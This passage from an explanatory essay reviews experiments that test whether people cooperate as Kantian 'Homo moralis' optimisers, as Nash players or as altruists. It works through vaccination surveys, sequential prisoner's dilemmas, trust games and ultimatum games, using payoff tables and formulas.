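This is good evidence that parents vaccinate more than the Nash model predicts, but weaker evidence that they reason as Kantians. The Kantian model predicts more vaccination than the Nash model for every kind of parent, so anything else that raises vaccination above the Nash level, possibly altruism, will also look like evidence for the Kantian model. De Donder and colleagues describe a 2012 influenza study by Shim and others, who estimated that 27 percent of people would get vaccinated if everyone were selfish. With the altruism they inferred from people's answers,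 the estimate rose to 34 percent, against an ideal of 46 percent.

The results also depend heavily on the size of the bonus. An American parent with average beliefs vaccinates under the Nash model only if the bonus is above about 0.007, and the risk of measles hardly affects the decision. The researchers did not measure the bonus. They looked for the average that best fitted the data, but it differed between the two models, so they gave both an average of 0.003 and checked other values. Using the best value for each model would have given the Nash model a better chance. De Donder and colleagues acknowledge that some countries make vaccination easier, for example by offering it in schools, and that a mixture of Kantian and Nash parents might fit better than either model alone.

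They also ran a second survey, with 1,243 responses from the United States and 1,490 from France, that asked about motives more directly. Nash optimisers should be less willing to vaccinate when others already do, but few people answered that way.

| | Encouraged to vaccinate | No difference | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| If herd immunity already exists, United States | 68% | 25% | 6% |
| If herd immunity already exists, France | 58% | 35% | 7% |
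| On learning that others have vaccinated, United States | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| On learning that others have vaccinated, France | 46% | 51% | 3% |

These answers count against simple free riding, but they don't fit the Kantian model very well either. In that model, too, parents gain less from a common increase in vaccination when coverage is already high. With the researchers' formula for North America, the extra protection from scaling up everyone's vaccination is about a quarter as large at 95 percent coverage as at 90 percent. People who feel encouraged by others may be conditional Kantians, who do their part once enough others do. They may also be following a custom, or inferring that a vaccine is safe because so many parents choose it.

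Among people who had vaccinated a child or would do so, 73 percent in both the United States and France said that protecting their own child was a very important reason. Contributing to herd immunity was very important to 55 percent of the Americans and 46 percent of the French. Among those who had not vaccinated or would not, 31 percent of the Americans and 24 percent of the French said a very important reason was that high coverage would keep their child safe anyway, which is free-rider reasoning.

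People may also give reasons that sound good without acting on them. The same is true of moral judgements, since people give up nothing by saying that an action would be wrong if everyone did it. Salonia cites work on such judgements by Levine and colleagues (2020) among the experimental evidence for universalisation. To learn whether this reasoning changes what people do, researchers need to study choices in which people have something to lose.

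### A game against the weather

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gave 20 students in Barcelona a choice between a circle and a square. What they earned also depended on whether the temperature in Istanbul was above 16 degrees:

| | 16 degrees or below | Above 16 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Circle** | €10 | €1 |
| **Square** | €15 | €6 |

The square pays €5 more whatever the weather, and all 20 students chose it. Another 46 people played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, in which an anonymous partner's choice of circle or square replaced the weather. Thirteen of them (28 percent) cooperated by choosing the circle, close to the six in twenty of Hofstadter's friends who cooperated in his postal game. Confusion about the payoffs cannot easily explain the difference between the two versions, because the table was equally easy to read in both.

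When the researchers assured participants that their partner was choosing the circle, cooperation rose to 49 percent, so fear of exploitation had apparently held some people back. About half still defected and took the €15 despite this assurance.

The researchers also asked people to choose the reason for their decision from a list. The cooperators' most common answer was that joint earnings would be higher, followed by the Kantian answer that they had made the choice they would like everybody to make. Few chose altruism or fairness. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre conclude that it is hard to tell from experiments whether cooperators have unusual preferences or optimise in Roemer's way.

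In this game, both popular reasons favour the circle, since two cooperators earn €20 together, a mixed pair €16 and two defectors €12. With different payoffs, the two reasons could lead to different choices. If defecting against a cooperator paid €25 instead of €15, a mixed pair would earn €26. A person who wanted the highest joint earnings and knew that the partner would choose the circle should then choose the square. A Kantian would choose the circle seven times out of ten, whatever they expected the partner to do.

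### Returning cooperation

Another way to separate motives is to let one player move first. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, studied 96 students in Zurich. Two cooperators got 30 points each and two defectors got 10 each, while a lone cooperator got 5 and the defector got 50. Before learning which role they would be randomly assigned, the students chose what to do as first mover and how to respond as second mover to cooperation and to defection.

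As second movers, 47 percent always defected, 38 percent copied the first mover (conditional cooperators), 9 percent always cooperated and 6 percent did the opposite of the first mover. The conditional cooperators are the most informative group, because altruism alone cannot explain their behaviour.

If the first mover cooperates, the second mover gains 20 by defecting and the first mover loses 25. An altruist who puts a weight of a on the other player's payoff therefore returns cooperation only if 25a ≥ 20, or a ≥ 4/5. If the first mover defects, the second mover loses 5 by cooperating and the first mover gains 40, so an altruist cooperates if a ≥ 1/8. Any altruist who returns cooperation would therefore also cooperate with a defector.

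*Homo moralis*, who gives weight k to what would happen if both players used the same strategy, can behave differently. Suppose this person would cooperate as first mover. If both players returned cooperation, each would gain 25 as first mover and lose 20 as second mover, a net gain of 5 across the two roles. Returning cooperation actually loses the person 20, so they do it if 5k ≥ 20(1 − k), which again means that k must be at least 4/5. If both players used this person's strategy, however, nobody would defect first, so the response to defection would not affect the payoffs. Cooperating with an actual defector would still lose the person 5, so they defect in response unless k is exactly 1.

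More generally, the weight needed to return cooperation is what the second mover would gain by defecting divided by what the first mover would lose. This holds for both altruism and morality, as long as *Homo moralis* would also cooperate first. The same person may therefore cooperate in one game and defect in another. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, found this among online participants who played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight. Participants cooperated conditionally more often when defecting would gain them less and when it would cost the first mover more.

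Conditional cooperation is therefore evidence against pure altruism, but other motives can also produce it. Someone who dislikes earning more than others may return cooperation but refuse to be exploited. Someone motivated by reciprocity wants to help people who have been kind but not those who have been unkind.

### Optimists cooperate too

A first mover may also cooperate out of self-interest, hoping that the second mover will cooperate in return. Miettinen and colleagues paid participants for accurately predicting others' responses, and found that conditional cooperators and unconditional defectors had very different expectations.

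| | Expected cooperation after cooperation | Expected cooperation after defection | Expected points from cooperating first | Expected points from defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 67% | 12% | 21.8 | 14.8 |
| Unconditional defectors | 35% | 21% | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| Actual rates | 47% | 16% | 16.8 | 16.4 |

The expected points are calculated from each group's average beliefs. A selfish first mover with the conditional cooperators' beliefs would cooperate, while one with the unconditional defectors' beliefs would defect. In the experiment, 92 percent of the conditional cooperators and 29 percent of the unconditional defectors cooperated as first movers. The two groups' first moves could therefore differ because of their beliefs, even if they cared equally about other people and about morality.

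Expectations differ partly because people tend to think that others will act as they do. Miettinen and colleagues estimated that participants' beliefs depended about half on the true rate of cooperation, and the rest on their own behaviour and optimism.

### Which preferences fit best?

The researchers used these beliefs to compare six accounts of what people want. They grouped participants who had made the same choices and gave each group the weights that best fitted it. They then counted how many people had acted consistently with each account, given their stated beliefs. The first column of numbers in the table shows the result.

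| What people care about | Share of participants it fits | Score after subtracting what the account permits | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Avoiding inequality | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Others' payoffs, with a weight that depends on who is ahead | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| The same, with less concern for people who defected | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
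| *Homo moralis* | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

An account can fit many people because it permits almost anything. If k is at least 4/5, for example, *Homo moralis* should cooperate as first mover and return cooperation as second mover, regardless of what they expect others to do. The account therefore fits all 33 people who behaved that way, whatever beliefs they reported. The second column corrects for this by subtracting the share of possible beliefs that are consistent with the account. It also sorts people into four larger groups, based only on how they responded as second movers. *Homo moralis* ranks first on this corrected measure.

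On the last measure, the Bayesian information criterion, *Homo moralis* comes only fourth, and concern for others' payoffs fits best. This measure allows for random variation in people's choices and penalises accounts with more adjustable weights. When the researchers treated all 96 students as a single group, the best estimates of k and of altruism were both zero. The data therefore do not settle the ranking. They include only one game, and some of the groups contained fewer than ten people.

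### A payoff that should not matter

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, collected much more information about each person. At Tilburg University, 136 participants played three kinds of games, six of each kind, and chose what to do in both roles. They also predicted what others would do, and the researchers paid them for their choices and for the accuracy of their predictions.

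One kind was a trust game. In one example, the first player can leave both players with 30 points or trust the second player, who then chooses between giving both R points and keeping 90, which leaves the first player 10. Suppose the first player is sure that the second would keep the 90. If the first player cares only about actual outcomes, R should not affect the decision to trust, because they don't expect anyone to receive it. *Homo moralis* imagines being matched with someone who acts as they do. If they would share as second player, R matters, because both players would receive it in the imagined match.

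For someone who would share and doesn't mind falling behind, trusting the partner is worth it if

2k(R − 30) ≥ 20(1 − k).

The left side is what trust would gain if the partner also shared, and the right side is what it actually loses. k must be at least 1/3 when R is 50 and at least 1/5 when R is 70. A person with k = 1/4 who would share at both values of R trusts the partner when R is 70 but not when R is 50, despite expecting to lose 20 points in each case. Neither altruism nor reciprocity predicts this switch. The design works only because participants might be assigned either role and reveal what they would do in both.

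Van Leeuwen and Alger combined the moral weight k with two others, for disliking to be behind and disliking to be ahead. A weight of 0.2 on being behind, for example, means that a person would give up 0.2 points to reduce the other player's lead by one. They excluded 24 participants with extreme estimates. Among the remaining 112, the median k was 0.10, and most people had a positive value. The researchers also sorted people into three groups:

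| Share of participants | Weight on being behind | Weight on being ahead | Degree of morality k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

No group was purely selfish. Adding reciprocity to the calculation barely changed the estimates of k, which suggests that the moral weight did not simply reflect a wish to reward kindness. Including either reciprocity or morality improved the fit, and including both improved it by about twice as much.

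Players with a k of 0.1 and no other concern for others would always defect in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but even this small weight can matter when cooperating means giving up little. In one of the sequential games, defecting gained the second mover only 5 points and reduced the first mover's payoff by 55, so a k of 1/11 was enough for the second mover to return cooperation. Half of the participants returned it. In another game, defecting gained the second mover 45 points and reduced the first mover's payoff by 35. No k would be enough by itself in that game, and only 15 percent returned cooperation.

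Assuming that people dislike risk, as most participants did in a separate task, raises the estimate of k to about 0.2 and improves the model's fit. Participants may also have been kinder because they did not know which role they would have. Earlier experimenters found more generosity under this uncertainty, and Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, found that drawing attention to it made people more considerate. Someone who has only ever been a seller may think much less about the buyer's position.

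### Turning down money

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many people turn down low offers, even though a small amount is better than nothing. One possible explanation is that they want to uphold a rule of fair division.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) show in *Social preferences or moral concerns* that a Kantian concern of the *Homo moralis* kind cannot produce these rejections by itself. Rejecting an offer never helps you in the imagined world where both players use your strategy. If you would reject the offer you make yourself, you would get nothing in that world, and if you would accept it, your willingness to reject lower offers has no effect. People reject positive offers only if they dislike getting less than the other player, which in this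 game amounts to spite.

Morality can make spite more powerful, though. Suppose the sum is €10, and a person gives weight α to being behind and weight k to the moral part. As long as they would accept their own offer, they reject any offer below

10α/(1 − k + 2α).

With α = 0.2, the lowest offer a person accepts is €1.43 if they have no moral concern, €1.54 if k is 0.1 and €2.22 if k is 0.5. Moral people care less about the money they are offered, so they are more willing to reject it to stop the other player getting ahead. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite earlier studies in which people with stronger moral views also rejected higher offers.

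But the result depends on how the formula combines the two concerns. The moral weight k reduces the weight on the person's own money but doesn't change the weight on being behind. If k reduced both, the limit would be €1.43 at any value of k below 1. Someone who thinks morality should also make people less spiteful would have reason to prefer that version.

Using Van Leeuwen and Alger's data, the researchers predicted that two of the three groups would reject low offers. One of these would give nothing to a partner who had no power to reject, and the other would give a substantial share. The two groups had similar degrees of morality but different attitudes to being ahead or behind, which could explain why only some people who reject low offers are generous in other games. But the predicted cutoffs for rejection were lower than those in earlier experiments, and the researchers treat the exercise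 as qualitative.

### The same formula, different thoughts

An experimental design that separates morality from altruism may still not separate morality from unusual beliefs. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that the moral part of the formula could instead describe people who think that others resemble them and will choose alike, or who imagine that their own choice influences what others do. If a selfish player thinks that their partner will choose the same strategy as they do with probability k, the player's expected payoff equals the utility of *Homo moralis* with that k.

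Asking people what they expect others to do solves only part of this problem, by identifying those who overestimate how many people act like them. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked for a single set of predictions for each game, after the participant had chosen. Someone who believed that choosing differently would have made the partner choose differently too could have given the same answers as someone without that belief. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking participants what they would expect their partner to do for each choice they could make themselves.

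Salonia describes an experiment by Chen and Schonger (2022) in which participants knew there was some chance that their choice would not be carried out. People who care only about outcomes should choose the same way whatever this chance is, because it reduces the effects of every option equally. People who care about making the right choice may choose more morally when their choice is less likely to be carried out, because they are then less likely to lose anything by it.

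In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player with k = 0.1 who expects the other to cooperate would normally defect, because the actual gain of 2 from defecting counts for 1.8 and the imagined loss of 2 counts for 0.2. If the player's choice took effect only one time in ten, the actual gain would count for just 0.18 while the imagined loss would still count for 0.2, so the player would cooperate. A selfish player who expected to be copied would defect however likely their choice was to take effect, because it would change their payoff only when it did. This design can therefore separate moral reasoning from mistaken beliefs, although someone who enjoys making a generous choice might also cooperate more often when that choice was unlikely to take effect.
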